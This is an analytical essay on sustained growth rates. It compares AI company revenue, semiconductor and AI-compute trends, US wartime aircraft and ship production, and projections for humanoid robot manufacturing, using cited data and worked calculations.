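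Adding the two companies' revenue together removes the effect of customers switching between them. Epoch AI put their combined revenue at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Growth sped up each year. By the end of October the total was about $131 billion, assuming OpenAI was at $50 billion. The combined growth rate since the end of July was therefore about 0.9 per year, down from about 2.1 in the first seven months of 2026. These totals are approximate because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud providers, while OpenAI counts only its share.

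### The dispute over extrapolating revenue

In May 2026, contributors to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, debated what conclusions this growth could support. The opening post called revenue perhaps the most direct evidence that AI will become a large share of the economy within a decade. It argued that revenue is harder to dismiss as hype than share prices are, because users pay for AI that they find useful, and that anyone who expects growth to slow dramatically has the burden of proof.

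One critic replied that a trend is not evidence about the future without an explanation of its cause. Another 300-fold rise would take Anthropic's revenue from $30 billion to $9 trillion in 2029, and a third such rise would take it to $2.7 quadrillion in 2032, about 24 times current world output. That can't happen, so something has to stop the trend, but the trend doesn't show when. The critic added that AI revenue is consistent with a bubble, or with useful but narrow products that never lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.

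Revenue at the sandwich chain Jersey Mike's rose from $2.68 billion in 2022 to $4.2 billion in 2025. At that rate, it would reach about $375 billion in 30 years and overtake today's US economy in about 60. The critic, who used the chain to show that any trend becomes absurd if extended far enough, mistakenly calculated that it would pass the US economy within 30 years. The error matters because the chain has decades in which to reach ordinary limits on growth, while Anthropic's revenue would reach the size of the world economy within a few years if its trend continued. A forecaster who expects Anthropic's trend to break therefore has to explain what will break it that soon.

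Defenders of extrapolation argued that revenue of a few trillion dollars a year, still growing quickly, would be strong evidence of AGI or something close to it, and that the companies were approaching that level fast. They said they weren't projecting the curve forever. Another contributor proposed that, without a causal theory, people should by default expect a trend to last about as long again as it already has. The critic objected that this rule always puts the present at the trend's halfway point, so it is wrong on the day any trend ends.

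The critic also offered to bet small sums, such as $20 to charity, that Anthropic would fall short of the extrapolated figures. By early December 2026 the company had not reached any of the thresholds, but no deadline had passed yet.

| Threshold | Deadline | Latest figure | Growth still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $125 billion run rate | End of 2026 | $81 billion (31 October) | 54% in two months |
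| $200 billion run rate | 1 June 2027 | $81 billion (31 October) | 1.55 per year for seven months |
| $70 billion to $80 billion in quarterly revenue | First or second quarter of 2027 | $17 billion (third quarter of 2026) | At least 60% a quarter for three quarters |

The critic looks likely to win the first bet, since two more months like October would bring the run rate to only about $105 billion. The third bet also favours the critic, because quarterly revenue would reach about $54 billion by the second quarter of 2027 at the third quarter's pace. The critic would lose the $200 billion bet if Anthropic kept up October's pace until June, but that would be a long time to go without slowing, and the company expects growth to slow.

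But the more cautious forecasts that the critic cited have also fared poorly. A leaked internal projection put Anthropic's 2029 revenue at about $150 billion, and the company's run rate was already more than half of that in October 2026.

The critic was right that extrapolation needs a causal account, but so does the expectation of a slowdown, because "large companies stop growing quickly" is also a pattern in past data. That pattern deserves weight because its causes are familiar, but less weight where those causes are weaker, as they may be for a product that a company can copy at almost no cost and sell in nearly every industry.

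### Revenue growth and capability growth

Revenue can jump even when capability improves steadily. Epoch AI suggests that this happened around the end of 2025, when AI coding agents became good enough for many firms to rely on. Something similar had happened with ChatGPT. OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022 and reached $1 billion in annualized revenue in 2023, after which its growth slowed to about threefold a year. On this account, each useful threshold starts its own S-shaped curve, in which adoption rises quickly and then levels off. Total revenue then keeps growing fast only while new curves begin often enough. The decay rule would describe one curve but fail for a company that keeps starting new ones.

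Customer numbers are consistent with adoption driving much of the recent growth. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about 12-fold, and so did the number of customers paying it at least $100,000 a year, from more than 950 to more than 11,900. The growth seems to have come mainly from more firms buying and much less from each firm spending more, although better models presumably attracted many of the new customers.

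Epoch AI expects that if AI stopped improving tomorrow, revenue would still grow for a while as more people took up the existing models. OpenAI's revenue, by contrast, went flat just as it released a new model. Forlini attributes this partly to a poor reception among users, some of whom preferred Anthropic's models for coding, and notes that rivals such as Google were gaining customers. A company can lose customers to rivals even when every product is improving, so its revenue can stall for reasons that have little to do with how fast AI is improving.

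Revenue and capability are more tightly linked over several years, because revenue pays for the computing power that developers use to train and run better models. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing, and expects to incur about half by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). To cover those commitments from sales, Anthropic would need far more revenue than it has now. If sales grow too slowly, it will have less to spend on the next generation of models, and capability growth could also slow a year or more later.

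## Semiconductors: a fast rate that lasted for decades

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, or electronic switches. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, has 80 billion. The number of transistors per chip therefore grew at an average rate of 0.34 per year for 51 years, doubling about every two years. Only the top 2% of American listed companies grew faster than 0.24 per year over ten years, about a fifth as long.

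Engineers double the number of transistors on a chip of fixed size by making each transistor smaller. This doesn't require about twice as many customers, or more staff and materials to serve them, as doubling a firm's sales usually does. The smallest features on the 4004 were tens of thousands of atoms wide, so there was a lot of room to shrink them.

### Four quantities, four rates

People use "Moore's law" loosely for several trends, which have had different growth rates and slowed at different times.

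| Quantity | Long-run rate (per year) | Best burst (per year) | Long-run rate divided by burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 0.34 (1971–2022) | 0.69 (1959–1965) | 0.49 |
| Performance of a single processor | 0.28 (1978–2018) | 0.42 (1986–2003) | 0.66 |
| AI-chip performance per dollar | 0.40 (2016–2025) | 0.65 (2024–2025) | 0.62 |
| AI computing power sold per quarter | 0.92 (2024 to mid-2026) | 1.79 (2023) | 0.51 |

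The long-run rates are half to two-thirds of the burst rates, whereas the software company in the earlier example averaged only 30% of its initial rate over five years. The ratios aren't strictly comparable with each other, though, because one burst lasted 17 years and two lasted about a year. Shorter windows would also give higher peaks in every row.

Transistor counts grew fastest early on. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on the most economical chip had roughly doubled every year, and projected another ten years of the same. In 1975 he forecast a slowdown to a doubling every two years. He reasoned that some of the early growth had come from layouts that wasted less of the chip's surface, and that little wasted surface was left. Growth could still come from smaller features and larger chips.

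The early growth rate would have worked well as a ceiling for the next half century, but it would have been a very poor forecast, even though it was only twice the sustained rate. If transistor counts had doubled every year from 1971, the leading chip of 2022 would have had about 65 million times as many transistors as the H100.

Hennessy and Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture* puts growth in processor performance, the speed at which one processor runs standard test programs, at about 25% a year from 1978 to 1986 and 52% a year from 1986 to 2003. Growth then fell to 23% a year until 2011, 12% until 2015 and about 3.5% after that. The fast period began when designers adopted simpler instruction sets and found ways to carry out several instructions at once. In 1986, the average rate of the previous eight years would have been too low a ceiling for growth over the next 17.

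Processor performance later grew more slowly, even though transistor counts were still climbing. Until about 2005, smaller transistors needed less voltage, so a chip could hold more of them and run them faster without getting hotter. When designers could no longer lower the voltage much without current leaking through switched-off transistors, heat stopped clock speeds from rising. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip, which speeds up only work that programmers can divide among those processors. A forecast of processor performance based on transistor counts would have missed the slowdown.

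### The dispute over falling prices

Quality-adjusted price is what buyers pay for a given amount of computing. If a new chip costs the same as the old one and is twice as fast, its quality-adjusted price is half the old one's. Quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell unusually fast in the late 1990s, and according to official US statistics they fell much more slowly from the mid-2000s. Economists disagree about how much of either change reflects technology.

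Some of the late-1990s burst came from shrinking profit margins. Suppose a chip costs $100 to make, and competition cuts its price from $300 to $200 over two years. The price falls at 0.20 per year without any technical progress, but this source of decline runs out as the price approaches the cost. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2008), in *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress*, found that Intel's margins explained only part of the swing in prices. Faster technical progress plausibly caused much of the rest. In the late 1990s the industry began introducing a new generation of manufacturing technology every two years instead of every three. If each generation halves the cost of a transistor, that change raises the annual fall in cost from 21% to 29%.

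The later slowdown is harder to interpret because Intel changed how it set prices. It had usually cut the price of an old chip when a better one arrived, but from the mid-2000s it often left the old price alone. The official index tracked the prices of individual chips over time, so it recorded little change even when buyers could get a much faster chip for the same money. In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2015) instead estimated how price varied with performance among newly released chips. On their preferred measure, microprocessor prices fell 43% a year from 2008 to 2013, while the official index fell 8% a year. The continuous rates of decline are 0.56 and 0.08 a year, a sevenfold difference.

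In *Measuring Moore's Law* (2018), Kenneth Flamm argues that much of the slowdown was real. He examines manufacturing costs and the technical characteristics of chips as well as prices, and finds that several of these trends weakened too. I find it plausible that the official index exaggerated a real slowdown. The change in Intel's pricing would have caused such an exaggeration, but an index-number problem can't explain why individual processors stopped getting faster at the old rate.

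AI chips have had a more recent burst. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on them bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. But the improvement was only 6% a year until mid-2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Measuring only the first 18 months would have suggested that progress had almost stopped, and measuring only the next 12 would have given about twice the true trend. The trend looks steady over nine years. Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016. That is also about 49% a year, or a logarithmic growth rate of 0.40 per year.

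### How the industry kept up the rate

Chipmakers needed a series of techniques to sustain 50 years of doublings, because each one ran into a limit. They print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. They moved from mercury lamps to ultraviolet lasers, then put water between the lens and the silicon to sharpen the image, then printed each layer in several passes. The industry now prints the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet light, which has less than a tenth the wavelength of the lasers it replaced. Transistors also went through a series of changes in materials and shape. The smooth exponential is the sum of many S-shaped curves, and the trend would have seemed to end with each one if nobody had been developing the next.

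Companies had to coordinate the timing of these changes. A new generation of chips requires new printing machines, masks, chemicals and design software, mostly from different companies, and a machine that arrives two years before its chemicals earns nothing until they arrive. From 1992 the American industry published a roadmap of what each generation would need and when, which became international later in the decade. The roadmap probably made the trend partly self-fulfilling, since a supplier that expected its rivals to meet the date had a strong reason to meet it too. It could also have held back a company that might have moved faster alone. The industry published the last edition in the mid-2010s, when few companies could still afford to compete at the leading edge.

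The doublings also took more and more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017) that keeping up the two-year doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They counted researchers by dividing companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. The estimate implies that research productivity in semiconductors fell by about 6.8% a year, as The Register reported in *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). At that pace, productivity falls to an eighteenth of its starting level in a little over 40 years.

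Each doubling therefore needed about 14% more researchers than the one before. We can use this to estimate what would have happened if the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, assuming that the difficulty of the next step depends on how far the technology has already come. The growth rate would have fallen by about 12% with each doubling:

A(t) = (1 + 0.067t)^5.2

Here A(t) is the factor by which transistor density has risen after t years. With a fixed research staff, density would have risen about 1,100-fold over 43 years (the actual increase was about three million-fold), and its growth rate would have dropped from 0.35 to 0.09 per year. Even that slowdown would have been much more gradual than the one fast-growing software companies go through.

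The estimate may overstate the decline in research productivity, because research spending also pays for better designs and products that do not raise density. Difficulty might also rise with time for other reasons, such as more complicated factories. But the decline itself is hard to dispute, because the industry's research effort grew enormously while the doubling time stayed about the same. A steady growth rate in output can depend on a steadily growing input, in which case it will fall if the input stops growing.

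### Computing power since 2023

Total computing power grows when chips improve and when more of them are sold. Epoch AI measures the total in H100-equivalents, so a chip that does 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100s. The operations are 8-bit calculations, a low-precision kind that AI systems use heavily.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024. The slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July.

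Other growth figures differ because analysts measure different things. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of all Nvidia chips in use, not just those sold each quarter, has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. A separate estimate for all major chip designers, 3.3-fold a year since 2022, includes the 2023 surge. When sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the installed total grows at the same rate, but after a surge it keeps growing quickly for a while even if sales have slowed.

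Capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, has grown faster still. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The continuous rates are 1.53 and 0.96 per year.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) helps explain how the capacity to run models can grow faster than computing capacity. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chips must read the model's parameters and a stored record of the conversation from memory, and their arithmetic units often sit idle until the data arrives. Faster memory helps agents most because they work with long records. The analysis estimated that the memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips was growing 4.1-fold a year and their computing capacity 3.4-fold. Once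 memory is fast enough, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, so the slower of the two rates limits long-run growth. Li's 4.6-fold increase is therefore a doubtful guide to the next five years, and Epoch AI expects the pace to slow.

### Was 2023 a burst of reallocation?

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for Nvidia, which sold most of the world's AI chips in 2023, show how brief the fastest growth was.

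| Quarter | AI chips sold | H100-equivalents | Growth rate of H100-equivalents (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | 226,000 | 71,000 | – |
| Q3 2022 | 221,000 | 74,000 | 0.1 |
| Q4 2022 | 174,000 | 77,000 | 0.2 |
| Q1 2023 | 152,000 | 92,000 | 0.7 |
| Q2 2023 | 274,000 | 212,000 | 3.3 |
| Q3 2023 | 400,000 | 343,000 | 1.9 |
| Q4 2023 | 466,000 | 450,000 | 1.1 |
| Q1 2024 | 690,000 | 571,000 | 1.0 |

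Computing power sold grew 5.8-fold from the last quarter of 2022 to the last quarter of 2023, and the second quarter of 2023 contributed 47% of that growth in logarithmic terms. By the end of 2023, growth was already close to its later pace. The surge also looks larger because it is measured from a slump, in which unit sales fell by a third between the second quarter of 2022 and the first quarter of 2023. From the second quarter of 2022 to the end of 2023, growth averaged 3.4-fold a year.

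Spending followed a similar pattern. We can use Epoch AI's data on what buyers paid for each type of chip to split the growth into inflation-adjusted spending and performance per dollar.

| Period | Spending | Performance per dollar | Total performance sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 to Q4 2023 (nine months) | 4.1-fold | 1.0-fold | 4.0-fold |
| Q4 2023 to Q4 2024 | 2.5-fold | 1.4-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Q4 2024 to Q4 2025 | 1.6-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |

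The H100 did about three times as much work as its predecessor, but it cost about twice as much, and the mix of chips on sale gave buyers no more performance per dollar at the end of 2023 than at the start. Almost all of the year's growth came from extra spending. (The totals differ somewhat from the H100-equivalent figures because they use another measure of performance and leave out a few chips.)

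Factories could meet that spending because AI chips were a small part of what they made. An H100 is a large chip, about 814 square millimetres, so a standard silicon wafer holds roughly 60. The 442,000 chips of this design that Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2023 would have needed 7,000 to 10,000 wafers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them, shipped about three million wafers of all kinds in an average quarter that year, well below its 2022 level. If a tenth of those wafers used a suitable process, Nvidia needed about 3% of that tenth.

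I think growth in 2023 came mainly from a burst of reallocation of wafers to AI chips, helped by a new chip generation and a low starting point. Reallocation could not have sustained sixfold growth. Starting from 3% of suitable wafers, AI chips would take all of them in about five years if their wafer use doubled every year, and in about two years if it grew sixfold every year.

Part of the growth, however, was real expansion. The main shortage in 2023 was in advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and TSMC had to build new capacity for it. Sales of computing power have also kept growing 2.5-fold a year since then, so by mid-2026 the industry was selling about ten times as much per quarter as at the end of 2023. If the burst had only taken capacity from other products, it would probably have faded sooner.

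AI developers can still grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If a developer started with a tenth of the world's AI computing power and grew fourfold a year while the world total grew 2.5-fold, it would own the entire total in about five years.

### How fast chip output can expand

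Demand doesn't seem to limit growth to 2.5-fold a year. *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated that the number of tokens users want grows roughly tenfold a year, although Epoch AI calls its demand estimates highly uncertain. It is harder to say how much faster factories could increase output if buyers offered still more money.

The main argument that supply will respond slowly is that new factories take years to build. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. A company that decides today to double its wafer production will therefore get little extra output for two or three years, whatever price it can charge. Until then, it can only use existing factories better or shift wafers from other products.

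The machines that print chips are another constraint, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes those that use extreme ultraviolet light. It sold 53 in 2023 and 44 in 2024, while sales of AI computing power more than doubled. Those figures support both sides of the dispute. AI chip production did not need a matching increase in new machines, since installed machines could switch from phone chips to AI chips. But if deliveries stay flat, the number of machines in use rises by a fixed amount each year, and once AI chips take up most of their time, output can keep growing exponentially only if each machine or wafer yields more computing. ASML also depends on specialised suppliers, such as the maker of its mirrors, so a calculation of how fast the industry could reproduce itself would have to include them.

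People who expect faster expansion can point to cases where a supplier has already secured parts and factory time. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped from its second fiscal quarter of 2026 to its third. It shipped about 65% more chips, and the average chip was about 21% more powerful. That is an annual rate of 2.77, but it covers one company and one quarter, so it is the kind of peak that a wide search will find. It is better evidence that chip supply can grow this fast briefly than that it can sustain the rate.

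Companies may run short of money before they run short of machines. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year. They can borrow or sell shares to spend more, and investors have been willing to fund AI so far, but spending cannot outgrow income indefinitely. If spending on chips grew 1.6-fold a year, as it did in 2025, and performance per dollar kept improving 1.5-fold a year, the computing power sold would grow about 2.3-fold a year. Sustaining the current 2.5-fold growth would require spending to grow slightly faster, and returning to sixfold growth would require spending to quadruple every year.

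## Wartime industry: growth that draws on idle and diverted capacity

The surge in AI chips in 2023 depended on diverting wafers from other products. Between 1940 and 1944 the United States similarly diverted much of its economy to war production. In January 1939 its factories produced 143 military aircraft, according to the Aerospace Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1945* (1945). In March 1944 they delivered more than 9,000, an average growth rate of 0.80 per year over five years.

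| Year | Military aircraft | Aircraft weight (million pounds) | Merchant ships (million deadweight tons) | Manufacturing output (1935–39 = 100) | Real GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | – | – | 0.34 | 109 | 8.0% |
| 1940 | 6,028 | 25 | 0.64 | 126 | 8.8% |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 89 | 1.16 | 168 | 17.7% |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 316 | 8.09 | 212 | 18.9% |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 761 | 19.27 | 258 | 17.0% |
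| 1944 | 95,272 | 1,101 | 16.30 | 252 | 7.9% |
| 1945 | 45,377 (to August) | – | 6.96 (to June) | 214 | −1.0% |

The aircraft counts come from *Aircraft and Equipment*, a chapter of the Army Air Forces' wartime statistics. The aircraft weights include spare parts and come from Levenson's *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (1944) and, for 1940 and 1944, from an official air force history, *The Production Record*. The ship deliveries come from the U.S. Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress for the Period Ended June 30 1945* (1946) and include some vessels for the armed forces. A deadweight ton is a ton of carrying capacity. The Federal Reserve compiled the manufacturing index, and the GDP figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2025).

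### Slower growth in wider units

The same mobilization gives very different growth rates depending on how much of the economy we include.

| What grew | Fastest year (per year) | Average, 1940–44 (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | 2.11 (1942) | 1.38 |
| Merchant ship tonnage | 1.94 (1942) | 0.81 |
| Weight of all military aircraft | 1.29 (1941) | 0.95 |
| Number of military aircraft | 1.17 (1941) | 0.69 |
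| Manufacturing output | 0.29 (1941) | 0.17 |
| Real GDP | 0.17 (1942) | 0.14 |

Suppose an economy has 1,000 workers, of whom 10 build aircraft. If 90 car workers switch to aircraft and are just as productive there, aircraft output rises tenfold and total output stays the same. If the economy also hires 100 people who had no work, total output rises by about 10%. A small industry can grow very fast by taking workers and materials from other industries, but the output those industries lose offsets its gain.

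Even the GDP figures overstate what the economy could sustain, because they start in a depression and stop near the wartime peak. Real GDP fell 11.6% in 1946. From 1929 to 1948, both years of low unemployment, it grew at an average rate of 0.034 per year, about a fifth of the rate in the fastest year of the war.

### Where the extra output came from

US unemployment fell from 14.6% in 1940 to 1.2% in 1944, by the usual official estimate. Putting that many people to work is a one-time gain that raises employment by about 16%. Real GDP grew 77% in those four years, so most of the increase came from other sources. Economists dispute the exact unemployment rate, but Ilzetzki (2023) notes in *Learning by Necessity* that the economy was close to full employment by the time the United States entered the war in December 1941.

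After that, much of the new labour came from people who had not been looking for jobs. The number of women making airframes, engines and propellers rose from 23,000 in January 1942 to almost 500,000. The average working week in airframe plants also rose, from 40.6 hours in January 1940 to 48.9 in January 1942, a gain of 20%, but it had fallen to about 46 hours by that summer.

Civilian industries gave up materials, managers and factory space. The car industry used 18% of the country's steel and 80% of its rubber in 1939, according to Field's *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (2018), and the government stopped civilian car production in early 1942. Car companies later managed half of the workers in aircraft-engine plants. Inflation-adjusted private investment fell by about two-thirds between 1941 and 1943, while consumer spending hardly changed. Government purchases rose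 from 9% of GDP at the start of the war to 44% in 1945, so their share could have grown at most another 2.3-fold, even if the government had bought everything the country produced.

Car makers needed time to adapt to building aircraft. Ford built a huge plant at Willow Run, Michigan, and planned from the outset to make B-24 bombers on an assembly line. Ford delivered 24 in 1942, 1,291 in 1943 and 3,991 in 1944. *The Production Record* reports that Ford started production later than most aircraft companies because it had trouble adapting car-making methods.

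Standard designs helped both industries. Shipyards built the Liberty ship, a simple cargo vessel, to an almost unchanging plan and welded it from large prefabricated sections. Aircraft plants kept producing basic models while separate modification centres added the guns, armour or fuel tanks each theatre of war needed. Managers could then divide the work into simple steps and teach each step to people who had never worked in a factory.

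### Learning by doing

Producers often need less labour per unit as they gain experience. An experience curve describes this with a constant percentage fall in labour or cost each time cumulative output doubles:

h(N) = h(1) × N^(−b)

Here h(N) is the labour needed for the Nth unit. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies this labour by 2^(−b), so if b is 0.32, labour per unit falls by 20% per doubling.

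The Maritime Commission's figures allow a rough estimate of learning in Liberty ship production, using building time in place of labour. The first two ships took about 35 weeks each. By December 1942, after 544 deliveries, the average was 55 days, and by December 1943, after 1,776, it was 39.2 days. Building time fell by about 17% per doubling of cumulative deliveries up to the end of 1942 and 18% per doubling in 1943. These estimates may overstate learning, since a yard can also finish a ship sooner by assigning more workers to it.

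Labour per unit fell faster with cumulative output in aircraft production. Boeing's Seattle plant cut the labour needed to build a B-17 bomber from 35,400 hours in January 1943 to 18,600 a year later, while its cumulative output since 1940 rose from 1,456 to 3,796 bombers, a fall of about 37% for each doubling of cumulative output. Aircraft companies were also changing their production methods, so the fall reflects new tools and better organization as well as practice, and there is little reason to expect the same percentage in another industry.

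Learning can't sustain exponential growth with a fixed workforce. Suppose labour per unit falls by 17% per doubling, which makes b about 0.27. The rate of production is then proportional to N^0.27, and solving for output over time gives

output per year ∝ t^0.37

The growth rate of output is 0.37/t, where t is time in years. It falls from 0.37 per year at the end of the first year to 0.07 at the end of the fifth, because each doubling of experience takes longer than the one before. The exponential phase of the wartime expansion needed more workers as well as better-trained ones.

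In Levenson's monthly data, the weight of aircraft delivered per month rose 30-fold between January 1941 and May 1944. The number of airframe workers, including those at subcontractors, rose 6.6-fold, and the weight delivered per worker rose 4.6-fold. In logarithmic terms, hiring accounts for 55% of the growth and output per worker for 45%. Some of the rise in output per worker reflects a shift to bigger aircraft, which usually need fewer hours per pound.

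The whole aircraft industry employed about 100,000 workers in January 1940 and 2.1 million in late 1943. Another 20-fold increase would have required 42 million, well over half of the American labour force.

### Supply limits and the end of demand

The sources of growth gave out at different times.

| Source of growth | When it stopped adding to growth |
|---|---|
| Unemployed workers | Mostly by the end of 1941 |
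| Longer weeks in airframe plants | January 1942 |
| Cuts in private investment | 1943 |
| More workers in airframe plants | November 1943 |
| Faster construction of Liberty ships | December 1943 |
| More aircraft weight per worker | May 1944 |

President Roosevelt set targets of 60,000 aircraft for 1942 and 125,000 for 1943, but manufacturers delivered only 47,675 and 85,433. Since demand exceeded output, the slowdown in growth in 1943 came from limits on supply. In 1944 the plants met their schedules with a shrinking workforce, so the later fall in output is weak evidence of how much they could have produced.

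Shipyards caught up with demand sooner. They beat their combined target of 24 million tons for 1942 and 1943 by more than three million. Deliveries, measured by carrying capacity, then fell from 10.4 million tons in the second half of 1943 to 8.6 million in the first half of 1944, according to the U.S. Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress 1944* (1944). The yards were switching to faster cargo ships and military vessels, which carry less for their size. The total weight of the ships themselves was higher in 1944 than in 1943, so a forecaster who used carrying capacity would have dated the peak too early.

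The drop was much sharper when peace came. Monthly aircraft deliveries fell from 6,968 in March 1945 to 2,819 in August, and the Maritime Commission cancelled 132 ships at the end of the war.

Forecasts at the time were more accurate for industry as a whole than for aircraft. According to Ilzetzki, the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the country lacked the capacity to meet Roosevelt's 1940 goal of 50,000 aircraft, but it produced nearly twice that number in 1944 alone. In early 1943, when industrial production was 16% above its level a year earlier, Time reported that experts thought it could rise only about another 10%. Manufacturing output did peak that year. A country can increase its output of one product many times over by making less of others, but it can't increase total output that way.

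### Did the productivity gains last?

Older studies of learning by doing compared a factory's productivity with its cumulative output. Ilzetzki points out that the military preferred to order from plants it expected to perform well, so rising productivity could have caused the large orders. To separate cause from effect, he used monthly records from 61 aircraft plants making 83 models, covering 204 combinations of plant and model.

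Ilzetzki's method relies on changes in military strategy. When the armed forces needed more bombers and fewer fighters, orders rose at bomber plants for reasons unrelated to any one plant's efficiency. He therefore predicted how much of a given model each plant would produce from the total output of that broad type of aircraft at all other plants in the country. He measured productivity as physical output relative to labour and capital, and adjusted for how intensively plants used their capital.

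An extra 1% of demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent in the average plant. If that estimate also holds for large changes, quadrupling orders would raise productivity by about 59%, and the plant would still need 2.5 times as much labour and capital. Over the following year, productivity responded 60% to 100% more in plants that had begun the war close to capacity. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". A plant that already runs day and night has no idle machines to switch on, so it has to find a better method to fill an extra order. The busiest plants also moved more work to subcontractors and were better at limiting absenteeism.

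The estimate may overstate the effect of demand alone. Several companies often built the same aircraft, and they shared drawings and methods, so a surge at other bomber plants could have brought useful knowledge as well as signalling higher demand.

Field asks what remained after the war. He compares 1941, before most of the mobilization, with 1948, when the economy had returned to civilian production and unemployment was 3.8%. His measure is total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain. Manufacturing output grew 1.98% a year over the period, labour 1.94% and capital 3.90%. With weights of 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for capital, that leaves

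1.98 − 0.7 × 1.94 − 0.3 × 3.90 = −0.55% a year

Manufacturing productivity grew 3.25% a year from 1929 to 1941 but 1.49% a year from 1949 to 1973, so a delayed benefit from the war is hard to find there too.

Output per hour, which doesn't count capital, grew only 0.04% a year, so the low result can't be explained just by the 1948 capital stock including wartime plants poorly suited to civilian work. A more serious limitation is that nobody knows how manufacturing would have fared without the war, and its productivity growth had already slowed before the war from 5.12% a year in the 1920s.

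Field accepts that the wartime gains in shipyards and aircraft plants were real, but argues that they were of little use later because most of those products went out of production in 1945 and many innovations were responses to temporary shortages. Builders who ran short of structural steel, for example, learned to make roof supports from kiln-dried wood, a technique they no longer needed once steel was available. Meanwhile, car makers lost several years of practice at making cars.

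Most of the apparent conflict between Field and Ilzetzki comes from what they measure. Ilzetzki studies the production of particular aircraft during the war, while Field studies all of manufacturing between two years of mostly civilian production. A plant could halve the labour needed to build a bomber without raising productivity in 1948, when that bomber was no longer being ordered. They also differ on how much wartime knowledge survived. Ilzetzki finds that, among plants that had been running near capacity, those with large wartime output patented more in the following decade, which suggests that some knowledge survived. But patents are only indirect evidence of productivity, and gains at a few dozen aircraft plants could easily be too small to show up in Field's total.

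### Robots from car factories

Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, applies the wartime precedent to humanoid robots that could do many physical jobs. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing roughly 1.5 tonnes each, while a humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms. If car factories switched to robots and produced half as much by weight, they could make

(90 million × 1,500 kg × 0.5) / 80 kg ≈ 840 million robots a year

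Todd rounds this to a billion and suggests the industry might reach that level in under five years. He expects costs to fall by about 20% with each doubling of production, so ten doublings would cut the price from about $100,000 to $10,000. If car factories could not be used, output would have to grow from about 10,000 a year mostly through new plants. At one doubling a year, reaching a billion would take 17 years.

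The five-year path requires tenfold growth every year (a growth rate of 2.30 per year), which is faster than American heavy bomber production grew even in 1942. A commenter in the discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up?* also expects roughly tenfold growth a year from a wartime-style effort, arguing that combat aircraft production grew tenfold in one to two years early on. By weight, though, military aircraft output grew 13-fold in the two years after 1940, or about 3.6-fold a year.

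Weight is also a poor measure of what a car factory could make. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 precision reducers, gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world's current output of some types of reducer would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year. They think production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030 if demand jumped at the end of 2027. From the 200,000 a year they project for 2027, that is a growth rate of 1.1 to 1.3 per year, a little above the wartime average for aircraft weight. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* is more sceptical, and expects 10 to 20 years between a working prototype and 100 million or a billion robots.

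Todd replies that human planners ran all the historical expansions. He guesses that superintelligent AI could make the process 2 to 10 times faster than any in the past, partly by managing factory construction and directing robots that build more factories around the clock. The wartime record gives this argument some support. The five largest airframe companies grew from an average of 3,500 employees in 1938 to over 100,000 in 1943, and according to a study cited in *The Production Record*, the time needed to build up management was one of the main limits on the expansion. AI systems that could be copied would remove that limit, and they might also find designs that need fewer scarce parts.

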